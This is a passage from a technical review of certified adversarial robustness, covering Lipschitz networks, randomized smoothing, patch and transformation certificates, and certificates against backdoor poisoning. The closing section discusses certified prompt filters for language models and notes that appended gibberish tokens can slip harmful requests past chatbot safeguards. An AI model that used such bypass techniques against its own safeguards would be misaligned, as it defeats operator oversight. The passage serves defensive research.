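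That model needed more training pictures than CIFAR-10 contains. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt using only the original data, ordinary accuracy rose but certified accuracy eventually fell, an effect known as robust overfitting. Certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 was 45.9% for a model with 64 million parameters but 43.3% for one with 256 million. They overcame this by adding synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

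The ImageNet results come from separate models trained for two radii. The model for radius 36/255 has an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. The model for radius 1.0 has an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, a substantial gain over the previous best Lipschitz result in the paper's comparison, which was 14.2%. At 36/255 the gain is 0.5 percentage points rather than the headline three, because an earlier and much smaller network, trained with synthetic images, had reached 40.7%.

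### Results with a vote: randomized smoothing

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to reach a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The figure at 1.0 is well above LipNeXt's 22.4%, although it comes from a much older and smaller network. However, the guarantee is statistical, and they measured these accuracies on 500 photographs, which leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points.

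The next large improvement came from cleaning the noisy copies before classifying them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) cleaned each copy with an existing diffusion model and classified it with an existing classifier, training neither for the purpose. They reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) identifies a weakness in this approach. The diffusion model misestimates the noise it has to remove, so the classifier receives images that differ slightly from those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand these errors raised certified accuracy further, and the paper claims new best results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

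Two papers from 2026 report high scores that should be read with more caution. One, by Dhar, Xia and colleagues, is *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. They combine a Lipschitz-limited network with random noise inside its layers, and report ImageNet certified accuracy of 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at 1.0, which they present as ahead of earlier leading defences. The 55.6% is below the 71% from 2023, and their baselines do not match other publications. They list plain smoothing at 48.7% for radius 0.25 and 36.8% for 0.5, almost exactly what Cohen and colleagues reported at twice those radii. They also list two older Lipschitz methods at 38% to 39% for radius 1.0, far above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues present as the best result for this family. The tests must have differed in some way, so the scores do not establish a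 ranking.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report 81.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, using a network trained without noisy pictures. Instead of classifying noisy copies, they estimate how the network would respond to noise by extending its behaviour at the clean picture in a straight line. Their own results cast doubt on their claim that the resulting certificates are valid. When they ran the vote on a network trained without noise, it classified only 8.4% of the pictures correctly, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 0.8%. The estimate therefore cannot be a close approximation of the vote, and the 81.1% should not count as a record for smoothing. The straight-line step assumes small noise, but noise at their level of 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 size of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 picture.

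Among the methods in the comparison that sample noisy copies, UCAN (2025) has the highest ImageNet score at radius 1.0, 50.1%. UCAN uses asymmetric noise, which is wider in some directions than in others, so it certifies a stretched region instead of a ball. Its score is comparable with the others only if the radius refers to the region's narrowest direction.

### Results for ℓ∞ certificates

Researchers who certify ℓ∞ changes with bound propagation use smaller images, usually CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and versions of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels at 1/255. A radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels. On CIFAR-10, such a change can have an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, four times the largest radius in the LipNeXt tests on that dataset.

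Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls steeply as the radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) re-tested methods based on interval bounds and limited its search to networks accurate enough to be of interest. That meant at least 40% certified and 60% ordinary accuracy at 2/255, but only 25% and 40% at 8/255. These are minimums, not the best scores, but they indicate how much harder the larger radius is.

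*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves ℓ∞ radius 8/255 out of its comparison of recent progress because Lipschitz-based methods, rather than bound propagation, have long held the record there. At 2/255, converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ certificates also gives competitive results. LipNeXt's certificates at ℓ2 radius 108/255 imply ℓ∞ certificates of about 1.9/255, so its certified accuracy at that ℓ∞ radius is at least 55.8%.

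Recent gains have come mainly from better training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) first trains a "teacher" network against attacks. It then trains a second network to give the teacher's answers even on attacked pictures, while penalising loose interval bounds. Training the second network to match the teacher's final scores gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than training it to match the teacher's internal features.

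### What a certificate costs in ordinary accuracy

Training LipNeXt for a larger radius lowers its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, from 57.0% for the model trained for a radius of 36/255 to 41.0% for the one trained for 1.0. Classifiers without such constraints are far more accurate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses an existing one that classifies 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

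In smoothing, more noise lowers ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had an ordinary accuracy of 67% at noise level 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Using less noise improves accuracy but also reduces the largest radius that can be certified.

Networks trained for certification by bound propagation lose accuracy because of what they must minimise during training. Ordinary training reduces the error on each picture, while robust training must reduce the worst-case error over the whole permitted region. Nobody can compute that worst case exactly during training, so developers estimate it either with an attack, which finds one bad input and gives a value that is too low, or with interval bounds, which give a value that is too high. A network trained only on interval bounds loses accuracy on real pictures because it must also guard against combinations of neuron values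 that no input can produce.

Melis and colleagues, like most recent work, mix the two:

training error = (1 − α) × error under attack + α × interval bound.

With α near 0, the network is accurate but hard to certify, and with α near 1 the reverse is true. The mixture is not a valid bound on the worst case, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them after training. Networks trained on bounds tighter than intervals have consistently done worse than those trained on intervals. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to the tighter bounds being less smooth, which makes them harder to minimise.

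Every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse, so certified accuracy alone is little help in judging which method is better. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, an earlier Lipschitz network called AOL has a certified accuracy of 49.0%, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained on the same data. But AOL classifies only 71.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* therefore compares whole curves of ordinary against certified accuracy, and finds that the leading method depends on which of the two a developer values more.

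### What it costs in computing

Certifying a prediction by smoothing is still slow. On recent data-centre GPUs, Lin and colleagues needed 9.8 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture by the standard procedure and 123.5 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. The ImageNet time is no better than the 110 seconds Cohen and colleagues needed on a consumer graphics card in 2019. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, a single CIFAR-10 picture took over eleven minutes, even with a compact network. Hu and colleagues note that most studies of smoothing certify no more than 1,000 test pictures because certification takes so long.

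LipNeXt needs only one run of the network per certificate, so most of its computation goes into training. The two-billion-parameter version ran on two machines with eight high-end GPUs each. One pass through ImageNet would take about 18 minutes on one of these machines, and training requires many passes.

### Loose proofs or weak models

Low certified accuracy has three possible causes. The model may misclassify the unaltered image, it may classify it correctly but be open to attack within the radius, or it may be robust but the verifier cannot prove it. A tighter proof helps only in the third case. Readers can use published scores to tell the first cause from the other two.

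| Model and test | Wrong on the unaltered picture | Correct, but no certificate | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 7.3% | 11.0% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | 7.3% | 36.9% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 59.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing (2019), ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 43% | 20% | 37% |

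On ImageNet, certified accuracy is low mainly because models misclassify many images. Even a perfect proof technique could raise LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 only from 22.4% to 41.0%, because the model misclassifies the other 59.0% of images. Better models have produced much of the progress in certified accuracy. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide without changing the method of proof, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Cohen and colleagues similarly improved smoothing's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by replacing a small base network with a much deeper one.

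On CIFAR-10 the middle column matters more, especially at 108/255, and there it is harder to tell real weakness from a loose proof. A Lipschitz certificate is loose wherever the margin shrinks more slowly than the constant permits, as in the earlier two-neuron example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks designed to avoid this, in which the margin changes at exactly the permitted rate, so the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

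For smoothing, the evidence of slack is that most of Cohen and colleagues' attacks at 1.5 times the certified radius failed.

Comparing the best certified model with the best empirical one mixes all these causes, because the two are usually different networks. Adversarial training tends to produce networks that resist attacks well and keep more of their ordinary accuracy, but verifiers can prove little about them. Certified training produces networks that are easy to verify but have lower ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained network that survived Athalye and colleagues' attacks in 2018 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Adversarial training can achieve more today, but even that older figure is nearly twice the 25% certified accuracy that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* required at the same radius.

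To separate the causes properly, a researcher has to attack and verify the same network. The only images left undecided are those where the attack fails to change the prediction and the verifier fails to certify it. A complete verifier could decide those too, but not for a network as large as LipNeXt.

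## Does a certificate show that the answer is right or the input untouched?

A certificate shows neither, because it only compares a model's predictions with one another. Cullen and colleagues state in Theorem 1 of their 2025 position paper that a certificate of size ε at an input x may belong to a correct or an incorrect prediction, so its existence alone gives no information about whether someone has attacked x.

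A classifier that ignores its input illustrates the theorem. It gives the same class with a probability of 0.75 for every picture. Under the procedure of the running example, it would receive an ℓ2 radius of about 0.33 for each one. Every certificate would be true, and would even understate the classifier's robustness, because no change to the picture, however large, alters the most common answer. On CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of test pictures in its ten classes, the classifier would have a certified ratio of 100% and a certified accuracy of 10%.

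The meaning of a radius therefore depends on whether the prediction is right. If the model classifies a photograph correctly, no picture within the radius fools it. If the input already fools the model, every picture within the radius gets the same wrong answer, so a large radius means that only a large change to the input could correct the mistake.

### How often a certified answer is wrong

Real classifiers do far better than this one, but many of their certificates are still for wrong answers. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran randomized smoothing on 2,048 ImageNet photographs with a network from Cohen and colleagues, using the noise level of the running example but only 2,000 noisy copies per photograph. At ℓ2 radius 0.14, 70.06% of the photographs received a certificate, and certified accuracy was 56.08%. If certified accuracy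 has its usual meaning, the share of photographs both certified and correctly classified, then 13.98% of the photographs, or about one in five of those certified, received a certificate for a wrong answer.

Zargarbashi and colleagues don't define certified accuracy, but they probably use it in the usual sense, the share of all inputs that are both certified and classified correctly. Their results on news texts make the alternative, accuracy among the certified inputs alone, implausible. For the largest change in that test, 14.6% of the texts received a certificate and certified accuracy was 14.5%. In the usual sense, this means the classifier got nearly all of the certified texts right. If the figure covered only certified texts, the classifier would have got about 85% of its most stable answers wrong, even though it classified at least 91% of all the texts correctly.

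The table applies the usual meaning to the ResNet-50 described above and to a vision transformer that classifies noisy copies after a diffusion model has cleaned them. "Wrong" means the answer differs from the benchmark's label.

| Classifier | ℓ2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong | Share of certificates on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 13.98% | 20% |
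| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 11.30% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 7.03% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.54% | 41.12% | 4.42% | 10% |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 78.96% | 55.23% | 23.73% | 30% |
| Vision transformer | 0.50 | 68.44% | 51.60% | 16.84% | 25% |
| Vision transformer | 0.75 | 59.77% | 48.19% | 11.58% | 19% |

At radius 0.25, the transformer certifies 14 percentage points more of the photographs than the ResNet, but fewer than 2 of those points are correct answers. A developer who reported only the certified ratio would make the transformer look like a large improvement. These shares depend heavily on the set-up. Carlini and colleagues built a similar system with much higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5, so a better system may have far fewer wrong certificates.

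The last column also shows that errors are less common at larger radii. The ResNet correctly classified 80% of the photographs certified at 0.14, compared with only about 45% of those with a clear vote but a radius below 0.14. So on ordinary photographs, a certificate is some evidence that the answer is right.

This does not contradict Theorem 1, which concerns what follows from a certificate alone. The link between radius and correctness is a property of one classifier and one collection of photographs, and a developer can discover it only by comparing predictions with known labels. The classifier that ignores its input lacks this link. An attacker can also look for inputs on which the link fails.

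### Certificates for manipulated inputs

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered pictures so that certified classifiers gave a wrong class together with a certificate for it. The pictures still looked natural, but the changes were larger than the certified radius, so the certificates remained, in their words, "technically correct".

The linear classifier from earlier (score = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) shows how a valid certificate can accompany a successful attack. Suppose the input (1, 0.2) truly belongs to the second class. Its score is −1.2, so the classifier is correct, with a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.2/5 = 0.24. An attacker moves the input a distance of 1.0 to (1.6, 1), where the score is 3.8. The classifier now predicts the first class with a radius of 0.76, about three times the original. This certificate is valid because the classifier assigns every input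 within 0.76 of the new point to the first class. The original input is 1.0 away, so the certificate does not cover it.

Ghiasi and colleagues compared the radii that smoothing gave to natural and altered pictures. They concluded that altered pictures have larger radii on average, but their results show this at all four noise levels on CIFAR-10 and only one of three on ImageNet. At noise level 0.5, the average radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.47 for natural pictures and 0.65 for altered ones, while on ImageNet it was 0.61 for natural pictures and 0.38 for altered ones. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet picture, so a more thorough attacker might obtain larger radii.

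Certificates that rest on a proof can be manipulated in the same way. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks certified by bound propagation at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. These networks certified the right class for about 28% of the natural pictures and a wrong class for about 33% of the altered ones.

Adversarial examples often lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a defender might treat a small radius as a warning sign. Cullen and colleagues say this could help to rank inputs by risk, but call it "only a heuristic". In the tests by Ghiasi and colleagues, it would have ranked the altered pictures as riskier on ImageNet at noise level 0.5, but as safer on CIFAR-10.

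Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. But it is a weak sign of an attack. In the smoothing test above, about 30% of untouched photographs had no certificate at radius 0.14. Where attacks are rare, most photographs without a certificate will therefore be ones that are hard for the model to classify.

### If the attacker stays within the radius

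A certificate does support a useful conclusion under one condition. Suppose an attacker turns a clean input x into x̃, and the system receives only x̃. Then:

1. The attacker's change is no larger than r, so x lies within distance r of x̃.
2. The system certifies x̃ at radius r, so every input within r of x̃ receives the same class as x̃.
3. Therefore F(x) = F(x̃).

If any attack stayed within the certified limit, the answer is the one the clean input would have received. So the user does not need to see the clean input or know whether an attack took place.

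Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard way to use a certificate in a system that abstains whenever certification fails. They add that the certificate must cover the change from x̃ back to x. With a norm, the distance is the same in both directions. But if an attacker inserts words into a text, the system has to certify the received text against deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original.

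In the linear example, suppose the attacker can move an input by at most 0.5 and the system answers only when the certified radius is at least 0.5. The attacker can move (1, 0.2) to (1.3, 0.6), where the score is 1.3 and the prediction is wrong. But the radius there is only 0.26, so the system gives no answer. The successful attack described earlier needed a move of 1.0, which exceeds the attacker's limit of 0.5.

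An attacker who stays within the limit cannot create new certified errors, because if a certified answer is wrong, the model would have made the same mistake on the clean input. With smoothing, this guarantee can fail, at the small error rate that the developer accepted.

The attacker can still cause refusals. A clean input is safe from this if its radius is at least 2r, because a change of size r then leaves a radius of at least r. In the table above, with r = 0.25, the ResNet gives a correct and certified answer for 53.61% of the photographs when there is no attack. For 47.62% of the photographs, it is correct with a radius of at least 0.50, so the attacker cannot change the answer or remove the certificate, except in borderline cases where fresh noise tips the vote. The attacker may cause refusals on the other 6% of photographs that it classifies correctly and certifies without an attack.

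The argument depends on the first premise, which we cannot check from x̃ alone. The same pixel values could be an untouched photograph, or one that someone changed by 0.1 or by 10. A program that sees only the pixels will issue the same certificate in all three cases. Measuring the change would require the clean picture, and a user who had that could classify it directly.

Reasons to accept the premise have to come from outside the picture, for example from knowing who could have edited the file before it reached the system. Looking normal is not enough, because a change that is hard to see can still be far larger than the certified radius. An attacker may also make changes that the chosen norm measures poorly, such as rotating the picture.

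Cullen and colleagues accept the conditional argument and agree that partial protection is better than none. But they object that in deployed systems, attackers don't have to stay within the radius and users may mistake the guarantee for a broader one. The conditional argument is sound, but its practical value depends on how well the operator can justify the limit on the attacker.

### When the answer ought to change

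A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, which is desirable only if the true class also stays the same. Suppose a system reads prices from black-and-white scans, and a decimal point occupies a single pixel. Erasing that pixel turns a price of 1.5 into 15, a change of ℓ2 size 1. If the system has a certificate of radius 1.5 for the first scan, it must read both scans as the same price, so the certificate proves that it misreads at least one of them.

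Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested leading models, including certified ones, on inputs altered so that people who labelled them saw a different class. The changes were small enough for the certificate to cover, so the certified model kept its original answer, as the proof required, even though that answer was now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. In the more familiar kind, which they call sensitivity-based, a change that means nothing to a person alters the model's answer.

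Certified accuracy does not detect this failure. A benchmark gives each test picture one label, and researchers apply that label to every input within the radius. If the model assigns the same label to all of those inputs, the picture counts as a success, even if a person would say that some of them show something else.

Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against sensitivity-based attacks lower a model's accuracy on invariance-based ones. They trace excessive stability to overly robust features in standard datasets. These features predict the class but remain when the true class changes. For example, if every panda in a dataset sat in front of bamboo, a model could score well by detecting bamboo. It might also be very stable, but it would still answer "panda" after someone had edited the animal out.

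A larger radius is therefore not always an improvement. With brightness values from 0 to 1, an attacker allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey image. A model with certificates of that radius for pictures of a panda and a wombat would have to give both the same class as the grey image. Only a model that always gives the same answer, like the one in Cullen and colleagues' example, could have certificates of that radius for every picture.

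This matters less for photographs, because the radii that current methods reach are usually small compared with the distance between pictures of different classes. The problem is more serious for simple images, large radii, and tasks in which a small mark carries meaning. In these cases, a developer has to choose a radius below the smallest change that would alter the correct answer, and the certifier cannot determine the size of that change.

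### Who should see the certificate

An attacker can also learn from a certificate, because it marks out a region in which no attack can succeed. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this region to find small changes to the input that change the prediction. While the prediction is unchanged, the attacker can skip the certified region around the current input. Once the prediction has changed, the certificate for the altered input shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original without losing the new class.

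The attack reportedly produced minimal adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller. Smaller changes are harder to detect. No certificate failed in these tests, since every successful change lay beyond the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 at noise level 0.5, the typical change exceeded the radius by 56%, compared with 72% for the best rival attack.

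The advantage was less clear on ImageNet. At the same noise level, the new attack had a median change of 1.14, compared with 2.05 for the best rival, but it succeeded on only 63% of the photographs, compared with 82% for the rival. Each median covers only the photographs on which that attack succeeded, so the new attack's median may be lower partly because it succeeded mainly on easier photographs.

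Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates confidential and release only the predicted class. Hiding the radius alone is not enough, because anyone who knows the vote share and the noise level can recompute it. In the running example, a system that reports "panda, 99% of votes" in effect reveals a radius of about 1.15. Even an estimate of the noise level helps an attacker. If the operator releases only the class, an attacker can still train a substitute model and compute certificates for that, though this takes more effort.

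How much it helps to keep certificates secret depends on what the attacker already has. Someone with a copy of the model can compute its certificates without the operator's help, and robustness research usually assumes such an attacker. In the 2024 experiments, the attacker could calculate how the certified model's output responded to changes in the input, which normally requires a copy of the model or a good substitute. The results therefore show that certificates are useful to an attacker, but not how much hiding them protects the operator. Cullen and colleagues leave that question to future work.

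Their advice also conflicts with the case for openness. In the 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues repeat that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates. Yet they also call for transparent code that outsiders can audit, and for clear explanations of what a certificate covers. They name OpenDP as an example to follow, an open-source project for privacy guarantees whose contributors check both code and proofs.

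An operator can partly meet both demands by publishing the method, the norm and the certified accuracy on a test set, and sharing the radius and vote share for each input only with its auditors. The published information should give the attack little help, because the attack needs certificates for a long series of inputs that the attacker has chosen.

A user who receives only the word "panda" does not know whether the system certified the answer, and so cannot use the conditional argument. The operator could announce a fixed radius and answer only when the system can certify the answer at that radius, so that every answer carries the same guarantee. But an attacker posing as a user could then submit slightly different pictures and note where answers turn into refusals, which reveals where the certified radius falls below the announced one. Limiting queries would slow the attacker down, but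 the operator still cannot tell honest users that an answer is certified without telling the attacker too.

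## Which attacks does a certificate leave out?

The panda certificate, with its ℓ2 radius of 1.0, covers only an attacker who makes a small change to the pixel values of one photograph and leaves the model alone. It doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the photograph, puts a sticker on an object before someone photographs it, tampers with the training data or copies the model. Researchers have developed separate certificates for several of these attacks, each with its own assumptions about what the attacker may do.

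### Rotation, shift and lighting

A norm measures the difference between two pictures value by value, so a change can be large in the norm while a person still sees the same scene. Even a faint brightening of the whole photograph exceeds the panda certificate's radius, and brightening it by 40% of the full range has an ℓ2 size of up to 155. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a larger change still. If the picture is made of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest change possible.

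*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) tested an ImageNet classifier that correctly labelled 74.4% of unaltered photographs. Its accuracy fell to 18.4% when the researchers searched for the most damaging brightness change of up to 40% in either direction.

Such a change may affect many pixels, but the attacker chooses only one or two numbers, such as a brightness shift or an angle. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) randomizes those numbers. To certify against brightness changes, the developer holds the vote over copies of the photograph with random brightness levels instead of random pixel noise. The proof for ordinary smoothing still applies because two brightness changes in a row amount to a single one, so the attacker only shifts the distribution of random changes.

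Rotating a photograph by 10° and then by 20° gives a slightly different picture from rotating it by 30°, because rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the grid and the program has to blend neighbouring ones. Li, Weber and colleagues therefore rotate the photograph to many closely spaced angles and certify each copy with ordinary ℓ2 smoothing. They then compute an upper limit on the ℓ2 distance between any rotation in the range and the nearest of these copies. If all the copies have the same class and the limit is below each copy's certified radius, the certificate covers every angle in the range.

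The system is guaranteed to give this photograph the same class when it is rotated by any angle up to 30° either way, with the usual 0.001 chance of error. The system was correct and certified for 30.4% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs. The table compares this result with those for other transformations, and with the accuracy of the certified system and an undefended model under attack.

| Transformation | Permitted range | Certified accuracy | Certified system under attack | Undefended model under attack |
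|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Resizing | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

When attacks change brightness and contrast, the certified system is far more accurate than the undefended model. It is about as accurate under rotation and less accurate under resizing, so for these two transformations the developer gains a proof but little or no measured accuracy. Li, Weber and colleagues explain that rotation or resizing alone is a weak attack on ImageNet, while certification lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs.

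Each certificate covers only the transformations it was computed for. If an attacker both rotates and brightens the photograph, the defender needs a certificate for the combination. Certified accuracy for rotation within 30° and brightness within 20% is 26.8%. None of these certificates covers a change of viewpoint or a new shadow. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

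### Stickers and other physical objects

In a patch attack, the attacker can change a small region of the picture however they like but can't change the rest. They can print the patch and stick it on an object. Mangal and colleagues list demonstrations in which patches made a model read stop signs as speed limit signs, and printed eyeglasses and T-shirts fooled face recognition.

A square covering 2% of a 224 by 224 photograph is about 32 pixels wide and contains roughly 3,000 values. Turning the square from black to white makes a change of ℓ2 size 55. A certificate with that radius would also have to cover a change of 36 levels to every value in the photograph. The norm does not reflect that the changed pixels are all next to each other, and their closeness makes a defence possible.

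Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use this fact by covering parts of the picture. The developer prepares a set of masks such that any patch of the expected size fits completely under at least one of them. The system then works as follows:

1. Classify the picture once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place, and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the answer stays the same throughout, return it.
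3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

A clean photograph receives a certificate if the classifier gives the right class under every pair of masks. This is enough because, if an attacker adds a patch, one mask hides it completely and leaves the same picture as the clean photograph under that mask. The classifier therefore gives the right class whichever second mask the system adds. A wrong answer under some other mask fails the test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the right class.

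The certificate guarantees that no single square patch of the stated size will change the system's answer for this photograph, whatever the patch shows and wherever it is. Against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet and classified 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly. Earlier certified patch defences classified only about 55% of unaltered photographs correctly, because they needed specially designed networks. PatchCleanser works with any image classifier and proves its guarantee without statistical error.

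The developer has to estimate the patch size in advance, and the certificate does not cover larger patches. *CertMask* (2025), which presents a faster masking method, still leaves unknown patch sizes to future work. Xiang and colleagues analyse attacks that use several patches or other patch shapes, which require different sets of masks. All these proofs assume that the pixels outside the patch stay the same. This assumption fails if a bright patch causes the camera to darken the whole picture.

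PatchCleanser's certificates are also less useful once the system is running. Xiang and colleagues certify only pictures with known labels and do not aim to guarantee individual pictures in use. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing the true label with the classifier's own answer does not solve the problem. Suppose a patch changes the classifier's answer for the panda photograph to "wombat". The classifier still answers "panda" when a mask hides the patch, so its answers disagree and the photograph fails the certification test. The system still returns "panda", but without a certificate, so the user has no proof whenever an attack has succeeded against the underlying classifier.

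MRCert applies up to four masks at once to distinguish clean pictures from patched ones, and can certify both kinds. With 16-pixel patches, it certified the right answer for 35.1% of patched ImageNet pictures, while the leading earlier method failed completely. The proof assumes that every picture is either clean or clean except for one patch.

Some defences guarantee an alarm instead of the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to pictures that the classifier gets wrong or for which its answers on masked copies disagree. But an attacker can then make the system refuse to answer, which Xiang and colleagues consider a serious weakness for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

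### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An ordinary certificate applies to the finished model, however it was trained. If an attacker has tampered with the training data, the certificates for the resulting model may still all be true. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some training examples so that the model learns to respond to a particular pattern, called a trigger. The attacker can then control the model's answer by adding the trigger to an input.

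The ordinary certificate still rules out some backdoors. If the system certifies the clean panda photograph at radius 1.0, no trigger of ℓ2 size below 1.0 can change the answer, whatever the model learned in training. But a visible trigger is usually larger than that, and poisoned training data may already have made the model wrong about the clean photograph.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers such attacks by treating the training set and the picture to be classified as one large input. The method trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training data with added noise, and has them vote. Because the samples are small, each contains few poisoned examples. For example, if 2% of the training data is poisoned and each model learns from 50 examples, a model sees one poisoned example on average,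 and about 36% of the models see none.

The threat model sets four limits on the attacker: how many training examples they alter, how far they change each example's features, how far they change its label, and how far they change the picture to be classified. The certificate guarantees that no attack within those limits would have changed the vote on this picture.

On a task with two classes of handwritten digits, certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method, which adds noise but trains on the full dataset, certified almost nothing once the poisoned share exceeded 0.5%. The 45% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignores its training data and always gives the same answer cannot be poisoned and would be right about half the time.

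The method requires a lot of computation because it uses 10,000 models for the digit tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Its guarantee covers only attackers who replace training examples without adding or removing any, so it does not cover someone who uploads extra pictures to a website the developer collects data from.

### Theft of the model and attacks on other software

An attacker can copy a model by sending it ordinary inputs, recording the answers, and training a new model to reproduce them. This doesn't require deceptive inputs or wrong answers, so a guarantee that answers stay the same offers no protection. Cullen and colleagues list model stealing among the attacks outside the usual certificates.

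A certificate also does not protect the software around the model, because it describes only how the model turns pixel values into a class. An intruder who replaces the model file, or who edits the word "panda" in the database where the system stores its answers, does not need an adversarial example. Ordinary computer security has to prevent this, along with faults in the program that runs the model. According to Mangal and colleagues, relatively little work has explored whether a robust model makes the larger system around it safe.

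### What a certified prompt filter promises

Many systems use a filter, a classifier that labels each request safe or unsafe before the language model answers it. Attackers have found that adding apparent gibberish to a harmful request can get it past a chatbot's safeguards. For text, certificates usually measure an attack by how many tokens (the words or parts of words a language model receives) it adds or replaces, rather than by a distance between pixel values.

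An early method of this kind was erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest form, the filter checks the full request and every version made by deleting up to d tokens from the end. It rejects the request if it classifies any of these versions as harmful. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions checked is the original. The filter is then guaranteed to reject the request, but only if it classifies the original as harmful. The extra checks also make the filter more likely to reject a harmless request.

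Requests that combine text and a picture are harder to certify, because the text and the picture may each be harmless alone but hateful together. Separate certificates are not enough, since each assumes that the other part is unchanged. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify both together in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They randomly replace tokens, add Gaussian noise to the picture, and count how often a safety filter labels the result unsafe. The guarantee is that the smoothed filter still labels this request unsafe if an attacker appends at most d tokens and changes the picture by at most a stated ℓ2 distance.

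One test of a certificate for a content filter used memes whose text and picture the filter classified as safe separately but unsafe together. Among 100 examples that at least one of the compared methods could certify, the certificate covered 3.07 appended tokens on average. With one appended token, it also covered a picture change of ℓ2 size 3.76. With five or more appended tokens, it covered almost nothing. The guarantee therefore usually doesn't cover an attacker who can append an ordinary sentence.

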